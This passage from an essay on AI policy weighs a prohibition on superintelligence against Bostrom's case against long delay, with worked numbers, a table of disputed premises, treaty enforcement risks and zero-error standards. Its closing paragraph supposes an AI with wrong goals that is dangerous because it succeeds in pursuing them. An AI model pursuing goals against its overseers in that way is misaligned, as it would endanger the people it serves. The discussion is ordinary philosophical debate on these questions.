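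A government could instead set a limit for the whole series. With a total limit of 1%, developers could release about ten such models before they had to stop or make them safer.

Vredenburgh also argues that a ban on the most powerful systems addresses only some of the danger. Drawing on work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many ordinary AI systems gradually weaken connected institutions until a shock brings them down, as deregulation weakened banks before a financial crisis. Small accidents may give no warning, because institutions can absorb them until the institutions reach a tipping point. Regulators would need to test how well the whole network withstands shocks, as central banks now do.

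### The case against a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, argued in a 2026 paper on timing that even a high risk may be worth taking. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing. His calculations include only people who already exist.

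An example with invented numbers shows the force of the argument. If people now alive have 40 more years on average, and success would give them 1,000, then building superintelligence now raises their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 96%. But that compares building it now with never building it, and the comparison with waiting is much closer. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk today is 20%, a one-year delay increases the expected number of today's people who survive to benefit as long as it brings the risk below about 19.4%. A ten-year delay would have to bring it below about 13.7%.

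Even in many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This assumes that people can still control the system during the pause, which supporters of the draft treaty deny.

Counting future generations changes the result. If 10¹⁶ future people count as much as the living, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than six in a billion. Häggström avoids relying on this argument because he thinks the danger to people alive today is sufficient to justify precaution.

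The two sides disagree about these premises:

| Premise | Supporters of prohibition | Opponents of long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Already too high, or impossible to limit | Acceptable, given the dangers of going without |
| What waiting would achieve | Time to learn how to control the AI | Little, until more capable systems exist to study |
| The gains from superintelligence | Can come later | Come too late for people who die meanwhile |
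| Whose lives count | Everyone now alive, and perhaps future generations | Mainly people now alive |
| A failure | Would be final | Might leave time for correction |
| A ban | Can work if countries verify it | Would fail, or be dangerous to enforce |

Gardiner's rule cannot resolve this dispute, because opponents of delay care a great deal about gains above the safe minimum. Option value offers more help, because humanity can still build superintelligence after a pause but cannot recover from extinction. In the example with a 20% risk, a pause that reduced the risk by one percentage point a year would be worthwhile for the first few years, even on Bostrom's terms. A pause in which nobody learned anything would result in deaths without reducing the risk. So the strongest proposal combines a prohibition with safety research and a stated test for ending the prohibition. The 2025 statement includes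 such a test, although a strict reading of "broad scientific consensus" could make the prohibition permanent.

Manson's objection also applies here to some extent. The draft treaty would require countries to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against countries that stayed outside it. If those measures led to a war between nuclear powers, the remedy would itself be catastrophic. This risk is plausible enough to take into account, and it is a reason to prefer inspections and agreed limits to threats of force.

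### The difference from a zero-error ban

The case for strong precaution depends on how large, permanent or poorly understood the possible harm is. It gives no reason to ban a refund agent that gets 5% of its cases wrong if the shop can correct every mistake the next day, but a zero-error standard would ban it. Häggström accepts that no precaution can reduce risk to zero, and says he would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Taleb and his co-authors propose avoiding ruin no matter what, which is closer to a zero-error standard, but their rule would not apply to a missed cancer or a car crash.

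Even an AI that met a zero-error standard could pose the danger that worries Häggström most. An AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous because it succeeded in pursuing them, and it might never misread a scan, misjudge a distance or fail at anything else it attempted.
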